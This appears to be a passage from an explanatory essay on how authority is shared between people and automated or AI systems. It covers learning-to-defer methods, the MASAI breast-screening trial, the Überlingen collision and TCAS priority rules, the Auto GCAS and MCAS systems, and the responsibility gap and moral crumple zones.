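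A rule with good overall accuracy can also make more errors on one group than another. In a test on offensive tweets, the classifier alone wrongly flagged tweets in African-American English more often than other tweets, by 22.6 percentage points. For a simulated expert who was equally accurate on both groups, the gap was 3 points. Choosing between the classifier and the expert by confidence widened the gap to 44.9 points, and Mozannar and Sontag's own method did not do significantly better. Whoever sets a trust rule therefore has to check the combined system's errors for each group, because they can't be predicted from the separate records of the human and the AI.

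### Busy, tired and absent experts

The basic method assumes that an expert is always available and always equally good. In a control room, however, forty cases may fall below the threshold in an hour when the operator has time for only twenty. The company can then treat her time as more expensive. If valuing a review at €70 instead of €20 brings the number down to twenty, the threshold drops to 0.85 for that hour, and she gets the cases where she helps most. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* describes two methods that build staffing limits into training. One of them, DeCCaF, also handles errors with unequal costs.

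Workload changes the operator's accuracy as well as her availability. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and Nguyen, 2026) models her performance as a curve that changes with the number of cases she has handled. Because each case sent to her leaves her more tired for the next, the system may decide a borderline case itself in the morning so that she is less tired in the afternoon. It outperformed earlier methods on several datasets. The curves come from psychological research on fatigue, so an employer would need to check whether its own staff tire in the same way.

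Absence is a bigger problem for an AI trained around a particular colleague. If it has learned to leave cross-border lines to the operator, it may be poor at them on the day she is ill. In *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts*, Dang, Montreuil and colleagues (2026) let the pool of experts change from case to case and their reliability drift. Their system keeps learning while in use, but it gets feedback only on whether the party it chose was right. It therefore has to choose at random now and then to detect whether an expert it had stopped consulting has improved.

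Dang and colleagues prove a limit on the system's "regret", the gap between its total losses and those of the best fixed policy chosen with hindsight. Over *T* cases, the expected regret grows at most in proportion to *T*^(2/3), so the bound on average regret per case falls tenfold when the number of cases grows a thousandfold. The bound holds under fairly strict mathematical assumptions and allows many mistakes early on. A content moderation team might accept random choices in order to learn. A grid company would do better to explore only in the safe direction, by sending some extra cases to people.

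### Rules that people can learn

In learning to defer, software decides whether the person or the AI handles each case. Often, though, the person sees the AI's answer and decides whether to rely on it, so she needs a rule she can remember. Mozannar and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, generated such rules automatically. Their algorithm searched for groups of similar cases in which people had relied on the AI when they shouldn't have, or ignored it when it was right. A language model then described each group by comparing its cases with similar ones outside it. One rule might be to ignore the AI on images of highways at night. Users practised on examples from each group and received feedback before they started work.

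The researchers tested this by having people spot traffic lights in blurred images and answer multiple-choice questions. Training with the rules improved accuracy on the traffic lights by about 5% without slowing people down. It did not help significantly on the questions, possibly because the AI, ChatGPT, already explained its answers, which gave users some idea of when to believe it. Some participants received no training but saw a recommendation to trust or ignore the AI with each case. They did worse and took longer than people without recommendations.

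Even a correct rule may do harm if people first see it on the screen in the middle of a task. The experiment was short and its participants were not professionals, so it is unclear how long the benefit lasts. The rules would also need rewriting whenever the AI's weaknesses changed, and people would have to unlearn the old ones.

### Mammograms in Sweden

In European breast screening, two radiologists normally read every mammogram, but many countries are short of radiologists. MASAI, a large Swedish trial, tested a rule under which an AI system decides when one radiologist is enough. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) describe the rule in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*. The AI system, Transpara, gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. For the riskiest 1% of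 examinations, the trial instructed radiologists to recall the woman for further tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. If the software failed to produce a score, two radiologists read the examination as usual.

A radiologist read every mammogram, so the AI never cleared a woman by itself. The AI determined whether one radiologist's judgement could stand without a colleague's check. The rule also required radiologists who read alone to have more than two years' experience in breast imaging, according to Lång, Josefsson and colleagues in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, the trial's safety analysis.

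The researchers already had evidence for the threshold from earlier studies of the same software, in which 87% to 90% of the cancers found at screening were in examinations that scored 10. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer imaging*, a review, describes a more cautious rule, tested on past mammograms, under which only examinations scoring 1 to 7 got a single reading. This rule would have cut the workload by 32.6% without missing any of the cancers that screening had found.

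Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results, which add two years of follow-up. They cover interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a normal screening result and before the next round.

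| | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of healthy women correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

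Radiologists did 44.2% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with almost the same number of false alarms. The evidence on interval cancers is weaker than some summaries suggest. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* puts "Fewer missed cancer cases" in its headline and reports 82 interval cancers against 93. That difference could easily be due to chance, since the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial was designed to show that the new method would not increase interval cancers by more than 20%, and it narrowly succeeded.

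Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer appeared in the following two years. The next screening round would presumably have caught some of the others, so those women were diagnosed earlier. Others might never have caused harm. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in low-grade in situ cancers (early growths that are the least likely to spread), which makes a large amount of needless diagnosis less likely but doesn't rule it out.

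The trial also can't separate the effect of the trust rule from that of the AI's other help. The software marked suspicious areas on the higher-risk images, though radiologists were told to turn on the marks only at the end, to limit the AI's influence on their first look. They could also see the risk score as they read. Hernström and colleagues wanted the score to influence them, so that they would look harder at high-risk images and raise fewer false alarms on low-risk ones. Dropping second readings explains the saved work, but the marks and scores may have contributed more than the rule to the detection of extra cancers.

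Another Swedish trial, ScreenTrustCAD, gave the AI a different kind of authority. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, an examination that the AI scored above a preset threshold went to a consensus meeting even if no radiologist had flagged it. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that one radiologist plus AI found about as many cancers in this trial as two radiologists did. It also gives an average across MASAI, ScreenTrustCAD and a Korean study, but advises against using it because the three studies addressed different questions. A hospital that wants to reproduce one of these results has to adopt the trial's rule for using the AI along with the software.

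### When to change the rule

A threshold that works in one place may not work the same way in another. The makers of Transpara calibrated it so that about a tenth of examinations would get each score, but in MASAI only 7.2% scored 10. The trial took place in one region, with one make of mammography machine and 16 radiologists, most of them very experienced. Kristina Lång, who led it, told Lund University that there is "a rather low bar to get started", since a hospital mainly has to connect the software to its existing systems. A new hospital would still need to check how the scores are distributed among its own patients and how well its own radiologists read alone.

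Cheng and colleagues argue that organisations should widen an AI agent's autonomy in stages and reduce human involvement only when measured performance has improved. The number of cases needed to show this depends partly on statistics. Suppose the grid company is considering letting the agent make decisions about cross-border lines, with a threshold of 0.90. For a trial period the operator decides, and the agent only records what it would have done. If it is right in 47 cases out of 50, or 94%, its true accuracy could plausibly be as low as 85%, which is below the threshold. If it is right in 376 out of 400, also 94%, its true accuracy is unlikely to be below about 92%. The sample also has to include difficult days, because performance on quiet afternoons is little guide to performance in a storm.

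Taking authority away should require less evidence than granting it. With the costs used above, an unnecessary review wastes at most €100 per case, while leaving a failing agent in charge can waste up to €900. The company should therefore write down in advance what will immediately narrow the agent's authority: a fall in its audited accuracy below the threshold, data older than a minute, conditions outside those tested, or a sudden change in the share of cases it defers. Someone can restore the authority after finding the cause.

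MASAI had a trigger of this kind. Before the trial began, the researchers decided that the AI-supported group had to show more than 3 cancers per 1,000 women when they checked the results after 80,000 had enrolled. The rate was 6.1, so the trial continued. Standard reading found 5.1 per 1,000, so AI-supported screening could have found two-fifths fewer cancers than that and still passed. The limit protected mainly against a severe drop in detection, and a permanent programme would need a stricter one to catch a moderate decline.

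A model needs to be retested after an update, even if the new version is better on average. Suppose the old version was right 93% of the time when it reported a confidence of 0.92, and the new one is right more often overall but only 85% of the time at that confidence. An unchanged rule would then let through cases that should go to the operator. With software agents, a supplier may replace the underlying model while the customer's permission settings stay the same. MASAI's results likewise come from one version of Transpara, 1.7.0. It is safest to run the new version on stored cases with known outcomes, then alongside the old version without letting it act, and to recalculate the threshold before the new version takes over. Operators should also take part in the tests, because they have learned to watch for the old version's mistakes and the new version may make different ones.

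### Room for expert judgement

Many professionals dislike fixed rules because they seem to discard what an experienced person knows, and this objection has some merit. Mozannar and Sontag point out that an expert may have information the AI never sees, and that the AI has difficulty learning when that information matters. In the AI-supported arm of MASAI, 169 of the 1,110 recalls were for symptoms that women had reported, such as a lump. A score calculated from the image would not reflect those reports. Radiologists also recalled only 38.9% of the women in the group that the AI rated riskiest, and recalling all of them would have caused many more false alarms. Lee and See add that people rely on trust in situations that procedures cannot cover, so no set of rules will remove the need for good judgement.

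But MASAI's rule left most of this judgement to the radiologists. It fixed how many of them would read an image, and they decided what it showed. A radiologist reading alone could refer a difficult case to a consensus meeting with a colleague, adding a check that the score had not required. The grid company could similarly let the operator take any case from the agent but not hand back one that the rule assigns to her. This would not settle what happens when both are entitled to decide and neither gives way.

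If the operator is free to take over, some of her overrides will be mistaken. Her case for overriding is much stronger when she has information the agent lacks, for instance that a maintenance crew is working near the line, than when both have the same data and she simply disagrees. The company can tell these situations apart by asking her to note her reason for each override, afterwards if there is no time before, and comparing it with what happened. If the overrides that mention maintenance crews usually turn out to be right, the rule should take the crews' locations into account.

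## Who has the last word when they disagree?

Suppose an operator orders a battery kept in reserve while an AI agent orders it discharged, and the company's rules let either of them decide. Without a rule for whose order takes priority, the outcome may depend on who acts first, or on whose order a third party follows. In aviation, the lack of a clear priority rule contributed to a collision that killed 71 people.

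### Fifty seconds over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet bound for Barcelona and a Boeing 757 freighter bound for Brussels were approaching each other at right angles over southern Germany at about 36,000 feet. One controller in Zurich was responsible for both. His colleague was resting, and he was moving between two workstations to guide a delayed Airbus on a different radio frequency. Maintenance work had disabled the visual alarm that would have warned him roughly two and a half minutes before the collision.

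Both aircraft carried the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which works independently of controllers. It interrogates the transponders of nearby aircraft and calculates how soon they will be closest. If they are likely to pass too close, it warns the pilots with a "traffic advisory". If the danger persists, it issues a "resolution advisory", which instructs them to climb or descend. The two aircraft's systems coordinate so that one crew is told to climb and the other to descend. The pilots have to fly the manoeuvre themselves.

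Germany's Federal Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Investigation (BFU) reconstructed the last minute from flight recorders, radar and TCAS data. The main events in BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) are these:

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | TCAS issues a traffic advisory in both cockpits. |
| 21:34:49 | The controller tells the Tupolev to descend quickly to 35,000 feet. Its commander orders the descent before the controller has finished speaking. |
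| 21:34:56 | As the Tupolev starts down, TCAS issues "climb" in the Tupolev and "descend" in the Boeing. The Boeing's captain starts to descend about two seconds later. |
| 21:34:59 | A copilot in the Tupolev points out that TCAS says "climb". The commander replies that the controller is guiding them down. |
| 21:35:03 | The controller repeats his instruction, and the Tupolev's commander acknowledges it. |
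| 21:35:10 | TCAS issues "increase descent" in the Boeing, and its captain complies. |
| 21:35:19 | The Boeing's crew report their TCAS descent by radio. The controller is busy with the Airbus and does not hear them. |
| 21:35:24 | TCAS issues "increase climb" in the Tupolev. The copilot repeats it, but the aircraft keeps descending. |
| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet. |

The aircraft would probably have stayed apart if both crews had followed TCAS or both had followed the controller. If both had followed TCAS, the Tupolev would have climbed while the Boeing descended. If both had followed the controller, the Boeing would have stayed at 36,000 feet, and the Tupolev had already descended about 1,100 feet when they collided.

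TCAS could reverse its advisories if a crew disobeyed, but the version on board did so only when the aircraft were more than 100 feet apart in the new direction. The two aircraft were descending at almost the same rate, less than 100 feet apart, so the advisories never reversed.

The BFU could not establish why the Tupolev's commander followed the controller instead of TCAS. He may have trusted controllers more, doubted that TCAS allowed him to disregard a controller's instruction, or not known that the other crew was probably receiving the opposite advisory. His crew had studied TCAS but never practised with it in a simulator. The Boeing's crew had, but their exercises did not include a conflict between TCAS and a controller.

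The rules would not have helped him much. The Tupolev's operations manual described looking out and following the controller's instructions as the most important means of avoiding a collision, with TCAS as an additional instrument. The same manual prohibited manoeuvres contrary to a TCAS advisory, so he could not comply with all of it once the advisory conflicted with the controller's instructions. The TCAS manufacturer's guide called the system a "backup" to air traffic control, yet told pilots to follow its advisories when they conflicted with the controller's instructions.

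The procedures of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for civil aviation, left pilots "full authority" to choose how to resolve a conflict, but its 1997 training guidance said they should follow the advisory. ICAO reminded governments of that guidance two months after the collision, in *ACAS Provisions and Operational Procedures* (2002). (ACAS is ICAO's name for this type of system.) Some people in aviation read the rules the other way, including a FlightGlobal contributor who argued that they gave precedence to the controller, because collision-avoidance systems were meant for places with no working control service. BFU listed the incomplete and partly contradictory rules among the causes of the accident, along with the Zurich centre's practice of leaving one controller alone at night.

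### Why the advisory now outranks the controller

A similar conflict had nearly caused a collision over Japan in January 2001. A Boeing 747, descending with controllers' clearance, ignored an advisory to climb, while a DC-10 followed its advisory to descend. According to FlightGlobal, the aircraft came within 10 metres of each other and escaped because the pilots had visual contact and manoeuvred violently at the last moment. ICAO's *Airborne Collision Avoidance System II (ACAS II)* (2003) explains that the Japanese investigation prompted the review that led to new rules, which Flight Safety Foundation (2004) dates to November 2003.

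Under the amended procedures, pilots must follow a resolution advisory immediately, even if a controller instructs them otherwise, "unless doing so would jeopardize the safety of the aeroplane". They must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction to the advisory, and ICAO attaches no exception to this rule. A pilot told to climb may therefore sometimes decline, but may not descend instead. Either choice loses the protection of the pilot's own system, but descending can also defeat the other crew's attempt to avoid a collision.

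The rule also ranks stall, windshear and ground warnings above TCAS, the collision-avoidance system, so pilots do not have to work out which alarm matters more. Software enforces part of this order. ICAO notes that TCAS falls silent and stops issuing resolution advisories while a ground or windshear warning is active.

ICAO gave two reasons for ranking the advisory above the controller's instructions. The controller may not know about the advisory and so may contradict it. The advisories in the two aircraft are also coordinated, so following them moves the aircraft apart. A bulletin for pilots, reported by FlightGlobal, adds that the controller's radar is slower and less accurate, particularly when aircraft are climbing or descending fast. At Überlingen, TCAS recalculated the time to the closest approach every second, while the radar picture updated every twelve seconds. The Boeing's descent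 became visible on the controller's screen only at 21:35:24, eight seconds before the collision.

The crews could not rely on their own eyes either. The aircraft were closing at about 710 knots on a moonless night, and nobody could judge height or flight path from a few lights. The same bulletin told pilots to follow the advisory even when they could see another aircraft, because it might be the wrong one.

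This priority is narrow. Pilots must not manoeuvre on a traffic advisory alone, and a resolution advisory comes only 15 to 35 seconds before the closest approach. The controller is responsible for separating the aircraft until then, and again once the crew report that they are returning to their clearance. In another encounter, a controller told the crew of a Boeing 737 to climb while their system told them to descend. Both crews followed their advisories, and the aircraft passed 1,080 feet and 1.6 nautical miles apart.

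Even with the rule, a controller may not know he has been overruled. He must stop giving instructions to a crew once it reports an advisory, but at Überlingen the crew reported 23 seconds after the advisory and the controller missed the report. In 2003, ICAO was still planning to study whether aircraft could transmit their advisories to controllers automatically.

### Two machines that take the controls

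TCAS outranks one person's instruction but leaves another person flying. Some systems move the aircraft themselves, and two of them had very different results.

The US Air Force began fitting the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) to its F-16 fighters in 2014. The system predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a digital map of the terrain. If the aircraft has almost no time left to avoid hitting the ground, the system rolls it upright, pulls up hard and returns control to the pilot. Its designers put doing no harm first, staying out of the pilot's way second and preventing collisions third. The system therefore waits until a pilot who knew about the danger would already have reacted. The pilot can still override the recovery.

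In 2016, a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a hard turn, and his F-16 dived towards the ground while his instructor shouted at him over the radio to recover. Auto GCAS, the aircraft's automatic ground collision avoidance system, pulled it out of the dive, and the student regained consciousness. By the early 2020s, the system's operators and makers credited it with saving more than ten pilots. Each counted save depends on a judgement that the pilot would otherwise have crashed. That is hard to doubt when the pilot was unconscious, but less certain when he was only late to pull up. The count also leaves out any times the system took over needlessly, which matter when deciding how much authority to give it.

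The Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) on Boeing's 737 MAX was supposed to make the aircraft handle more like earlier 737s. When a sensor indicated that the nose was too high, MCAS moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down. It used only one of the aircraft's two such sensors at a time. If the pilots countered with the trim switches on their control wheels, MCAS stopped, but it could start again five seconds later if the sensor reading was still high.

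On Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018, that sensor was faulty. The pilots did not know what was pushing the nose down, because their manuals did not mention MCAS. The captain countered it more than 20 times, then handed over to the first officer, whose corrections were smaller. The aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. On the aircraft's previous flight, the crew had met the same fault, switched off the electric trim and landed safely.

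After that accident, Boeing told airlines how to switch off the electric trim. The crew of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 did so in March 2019, but at high speed the forces on the tail were too great for them to turn the trim wheel by hand. They turned the electric trim back on, MCAS acted again, and all 157 people on board died. American and French investigators thought the crew's handling also contributed. Still, the accident shows that a crew can know about an override and be unable to use it when they need it.

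Boeing's redesign made MCAS compare both sensors and act only once each time they indicate a high nose. It also limited MCAS so that pilots can always counter it by pulling on the control column.

### What a priority rule has to settle

A person's decision can prevail only if there is enough time to make it. In the overloaded line example, the operator needs three minutes to judge the state of the grid. A sensible rule could give her the last word while more than three minutes remain to act, and give it to the agent after that. Auto GCAS uses the same principle on a scale of seconds.

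The rule for settling disagreements should favour whoever has better information about the point in dispute. TCAS, the collision-avoidance system, had fresher data on the other aircraft than the controller did. The Lion Air captain could tell that his aircraft was being trimmed nose-down, while MCAS, the automated trim system, had only a faulty reading. If the operator knows of a maintenance crew near a power line and the agent does not, her order not to switch that line should prevail, however little time is left.

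**Whether the action can be undone.** Let *q* be the probability that overruling the person prevents an accident, *H* the harm of that accident and *F* the harm done if the machine is wrong. Overruling the person does more good than harm on average if *qH* > (1 − *q*)*F*, which rearranges to

*q* > *F*/(*H* + *F*).

If a blackout would cost €500,000 and needlessly discharging the battery would cost €5,000, the agent should have the last word when its intervention has more than about a 1% chance of preventing the blackout. If the agent would instead cut power to a district, at a cost of €250,000, the chance has to exceed 33%. A needless pull-up by Auto GCAS usually spoils a manoeuvre. Pilots could recover from a single needless nose-down push by MCAS, but the system kept repeating it, so *F*, the harm from a needless intervention, included the loss of the aircraft.

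A party that doesn't know it has been overruled will keep acting as if it were in charge. The Zurich controller repeated his order to descend after TCAS had issued an order to climb, and the Lion Air crew fought a system they had never heard of. If the agent overrules the operator, her screen should show which order is in force and until when, and the agent's software needs the same information when she overrules the agent.

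The rule has to specify what the person must do to override the agent, how long that takes and how long the override lasts. If an override expires after five seconds while the original fault persists, the person has to keep repeating it. If the operator cancels a discharge, the agent should not be able to order it again during the same overload unless she agrees or a condition set in advance has changed.

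### The case for a human final say

ICAO's rules of the air, which Airbus (2003) quotes, give the pilot-in-command "final authority" over the aircraft. The argument for extending this principle to every shared decision runs roughly as follows:

1. Someone has to answer for the outcome, and a machine cannot.
2. It is unfair to make people answer for outcomes they had no power to change.
3. Machines will meet situations that their designers did not foresee, and a person may recognise them.
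4. A person who can always overrule the machine can correct it in those situations and can fairly answer for the result.

Therefore, a person should always have the final say.

The people who set the machine's limits can also be held accountable for what it does within them, so the need for accountability does not by itself show that the person on duty must be able to overrule the machine.

The point about unforeseen situations is stronger, and the MCAS accidents support it. But the power to overrule a machine also lets people overrule it when it is right. The Tupolev's commander used his final authority to continue the descent. The BFU accepted that pilots should in principle have the final say, but added that in this situation they have no better basis for deciding than TCAS.

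The principle also does not specify which human should decide. At Überlingen, the controller wanted the Tupolev to descend, while its copilot twice pointed out the advisory to climb. The commander's decision kept a human in charge, but the two crews needed a rule that made their decisions compatible.

### The case for putting the machine first

The opposing argument covers far fewer cases:

1. In some situations, the harm comes before a person can judge what to do and act.
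2. In a narrow class of them, testing has shown that the machine does better than people with the same few seconds.
3. The machine can reliably tell whether the case in front of it belongs to that class.
4. A mistaken intervention does little harm compared with the accident it could prevent.

In that class, letting the person prevail would do more harm than letting the machine prevail, so the machine should have priority.

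For Auto GCAS, all four premises seem sound. For the original MCAS, the third and fourth failed, because a single faulty sensor could make the system mistake normal flight for danger and its repeated corrections could destroy the aircraft. A machine with a perfect record in the right class of cases can still be dangerous if it misidentifies which cases belong to that class.

Another objection is that narrow exceptions tend to grow. Boeing first designed MCAS for unusual high-speed manoeuvres, and it acted only when two different kinds of sensor reading agreed. The company later extended it to low speeds, dropped one of the readings and raised the maximum tail movement from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. Each change needed its own evidence, because the case for the earlier design no longer applied.

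The argument for machine priority seems right where its premises hold, but whoever wants to give the machine priority should have to show that they do. Otherwise, human priority is the better default, provided the person has time to decide. Most organisational decisions allow hours or days, so there is little reason to let the machine overrule anyone.

### Decisions that must stay with people

Some people believe humans should make certain decisions however good machines become. On this view, a person facing prison is owed a judgement by someone who can understand what it means to be punished, even if a machine could sentence more accurately. The law sometimes takes a similar position. For example, the EU's AI Act will generally require two people to confirm a match from a remote biometric identification system before anyone acts on it.

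In *To Boldly Go Where AI Must Not Go Alone*, Lehle and Kaesmayr (2026) call a step in expert work a "non-delegable juncture" when people set the standards for doing it well and handing it to a machine would remove what those standards require. Their example is qualitative content analysis, in which researchers sort interviews or documents into categories. An AI agent may suggest categories, but a researcher has to accept, modify or reject each one, because a category is adequate if someone can defend it in argument. People also have to choose the study's concepts and discuss the finished categories with colleagues or with those being studied.

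Lehle and Kaesmayr's proposed software would not run the next step without a record of the human decision. That is more dependable than asking someone to watch an agent that is nearly always right. But a researcher could still accept every suggestion without thinking, and the record would look the same as if they had considered each one. Lehle and Kaesmayr present no empirical test and say each new field would need its own analysis of which steps qualify.

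This reasoning is persuasive where people are owed a human judgement or where the validity of the result depends partly on one. It is weak in collision avoidance, where passengers want the aircraft to miss each other and have no separate interest in a person choosing the direction. Decisions such as those in child protection fall in between, because families have an interest both in an accurate assessment of danger and in having a person hear them. A machine might therefore have authority to trigger an urgent visit but not to remove a child.

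### Authority that changes hands mid-decision

All the rules so far fix in advance who prevails in which case. *Human–AI Handovers* (2026), a preprint, proposes letting authority move back and forth within a single decision. It describes four states: the human leads, the AI leads, the two lead jointly, or either can stop or reverse the process ("mutual override"). The state can change when the AI has a clear advantage in predicting, the case needs judgement about its context, the risk crosses a threshold, or a legal or ethical limit requires a human to decide.

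The threshold for entering a state differs from the one for leaving it, which keeps authority from switching too often. For example, the agent might take the lead when its predictions are 10 percentage points more accurate than the operator's and keep it until the advantage falls below 5. With a single threshold at 10, control could switch every few minutes because of small fluctuations. A timer would also force a human review if a state lasted too long, and a log would record who held authority at each moment and why.

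The log would make disputes easier to reconstruct, and the gap between thresholds is an established engineering technique. Mutual override is harder to defend as a general solution. Letting either party stop works when stopping is safe, for example when the operator and the agent can each delay routine switching for ten minutes. But if each blocks the other's measure on the overloaded line, it disconnects at 14:20, and two aircraft on a collision course cannot stop.

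Allowing either party to reverse the other is even riskier. The Lion Air captain and MCAS kept reversing each other, and neither had the last word. A safer version would let either party stop an action but only one of them restart it. It would still need a rule for which party takes priority when waiting is dangerous.

The preprint derives ten propositions for future research and links them to possible measurements, but these are hypotheses, and the work has not been peer reviewed. The idea has some support from earlier research on adaptive automation, in which a system takes over or returns tasks depending on the operator's workload or other conditions. That research also gives reason for caution, since *Human–AI Handovers* itself cites findings that pilots often lost track of which mode their automation was in. Each extra change of authority is another chance for that to happen. TCAS and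 Auto GCAS avoid much of this difficulty because authority shifts to them only at a limit that engineers have fixed and tested, and only for seconds.

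## Who answers for a shared decision?

A priority rule determines whose order takes effect, but somebody still has to answer for any harm that order does. In the earlier example, the grid company's agent emptied the battery at 14:03 and left no reserve for a second overloaded line. Suppose a district then loses power for three hours. A shopkeeper whose freezers thawed wants compensation, the regulator wants an explanation, and local reporters want to know who is to blame.

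These demands can lead to different people. Causal contribution covers whatever made a difference to the outcome, including the agent, the engineers who set its limit, and the weather that loaded the second line. Moral responsibility concerns who deserves blame, which usually requires that a person knew enough and could have acted differently. Legal liability concerns who has to pay or face punishment, and a company can be liable even when nobody in it deserves blame. Accountability also requires someone to explain the decision. The agent helped cause the blackout, but it can't compensate the shopkeeper, and on most philosophical accounts it can't deserve blame.

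### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias, a programmer who became a philosopher, argued that learning machines would do harm for which nobody could justly answer. The argument in Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, has five premises:

1. It is just to hold a person responsible only if she had enough control, meaning that she knew the relevant facts and could freely choose among alternatives.
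2. With an ordinary machine, the operating manual passes control from the maker to the operator. The operator answers for a machine that works as specified, and the maker answers for one that does not.
3. Some machines keep learning in use, so neither the maker nor the operator can predict what they will do.
4. People often cannot supervise such machines, because the machine has better information or acts too fast.
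5. Society will not give these machines up, because simpler ones cannot do the same work.

There will therefore be more and more harmful actions that no one controlled enough to be responsible for. Matthias called this the responsibility gap.

One of Matthias's examples is a lift system that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so he misses a meeting and his company loses a lot of money. The maker can reply that the software had adjusted itself to the building and that nobody could have foreseen this particular delay. Matthias doesn't think requiring an expert to check every decision would solve the problem, because people build such machines for places where no expert is available.

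The usual reply is that people chose the arrangement. Someone decided to sell a lift that learns by trial and error, someone decided to install it, and either could have added a rule that no passenger waits longer than five minutes. Conn and Bode (2025), in *Establishing human responsibility and accountability at early stages of the lifecycle*, make this argument about military AI. A system is most autonomous when it is in use, so anyone who starts the debate there will find few people in control. People have much more control during research, design, testing and procurement, and Conn and Bode want to hold them accountable for what they decide at those stages.

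This reply casts doubt on the third premise. The lift maker can predict that some passengers will be stranded, even if it cannot predict which ones. Matthias anticipated the point and answered that a statistic about a machine's performance does not help to assign responsibility, because it does not guarantee that the machine will make no errors. That seems wrong, since a brewery that knows one bottle in a hundred thousand will explode is plainly responsible for selling the bottles, even though it can't name the customer who will be hurt. In a footnote, Matthias allows that the maker might be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning. If so, someone is responsible in many of the cases he had in mind.

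The third premise also fits many present systems less well than it fitted the learning lift. An AI agent often runs on a model that stays fixed between updates, so its supplier can at least test the version it sells, though the agent may still behave in ways that no test revealed.

Part of the gap in blame remains. If everyone who designed, tested and deployed the agent took reasonable care and it still caused a blackout, perhaps nobody deserves blame. The same may be true if a hundred people each made a small, excusable mistake. But the shopkeeper can still get compensation, since society, as Matthias points out, already spreads the cost of faultless accidents through taxes and insurance.

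Nineteen years later, Matthias put more weight on power than on prediction. The Irish Times (2023) reported his view that closing the responsibility gap means tackling companies such as Google and Apple, and rich people "who can afford to ignore every rule". On this view, someone is often responsible but hard to hold to account.

### Blame that lands on the nearest person

In practice, people often quickly blame whoever was at the controls, whereas Matthias worried that nobody would be responsible. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) names this pattern after the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a person with little control over an automated system takes the blame for its failure, which protects the system and its builders.

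Elish's main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally stopped the flow of cooling water. The reactor shut down automatically, as designed, but a relief valve then jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators had to infer it from the level in another tank. That tank stayed full, so they concluded that there was too much water and switched off the emergency pumps.

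Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* attributed the accident mainly to human error in a front-page headline. The operators had made errors, which Elish does not deny, but they were acting on false information from a control room that others had designed. Plant managers had known about the clogging for weeks and chosen not to shut the reactor down, and they had told workers to cut corners when testing valves. A presidential commission described these wider problems but also wrote in its report that "except for human failures" the accident would have been a minor incident.

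In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing her bicycle across a road in Arizona. The safety driver's job was to watch the system and take over in an emergency. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable, and in 2023 the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. The driver had been looking away from the road, so some blame was fair. But Uber had designed a job that people do badly, because it required watching a machine that rarely needed help.

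The phrase "moral crumple zone" can help investigators spot a possible injustice but not establish one, because the person near the machine may have had a great deal of control and used it badly. Investigators therefore need an independent way to judge how much the person contributed.

### Measuring the human share

In *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, Nir Douer and Joachim Meyer (2018), engineers at Tel Aviv University, propose a numerical measure of a person's responsibility when working with a machine. It covers only causal responsibility, which they separate from the person's assigned duties, legal liability and moral responsibility. They start with how uncertain an observer would be about the action taken, then calculate how much of that uncertainty remains once the observer knows what the machine produced, and attribute the remainder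 to the person.

Let *Z* be the action and *Y* the machine's output. The human share is

Resp(*Z*) = *H*(*Z* | *Y*) / *H*(*Z*),

where *H*(*Z*) is the entropy of the action, a standard measure of uncertainty in bits, and *H*(*Z* | *Y*) is the entropy that remains when *Y* is known. The share is 0 if the machine's output fully determines the action and 1 if the output has no bearing on it.

Suppose the agent recommends discharging the battery in half of all cases and holding it in the other half. The operator makes the final choice and follows the recommendation 90% of the time, whichever it is. Her actions are then also split evenly, so *H*(*Z*) is 1 bit. The remaining uncertainty is

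−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits,

and her share is about 47%. If she follows the recommendation 99% of the time, her share is about 8%.

Her share is 47%, even though she departed from the advice in only a tenth of the decisions, because someone who knew only the advice could not have told which ones. The share falls steeply as she agrees more often, which supports Douer and Meyer's main conclusion that a person can have the final say in every case and still contribute very little. In their model, a rational person's share drops below 20% once the machine is more than twice as good as she is at telling the two kinds of case apart. The share is the same whether she has to approve each action or only has the power to stop it, as long as she has time to decide.

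A high share is not a sign of good judgement, however. An operator who ignored the agent and tossed a coin would score 100%, while one who studied every case carefully and always agreed with the agent would score zero, even if she would have stopped it as soon as it went wrong.

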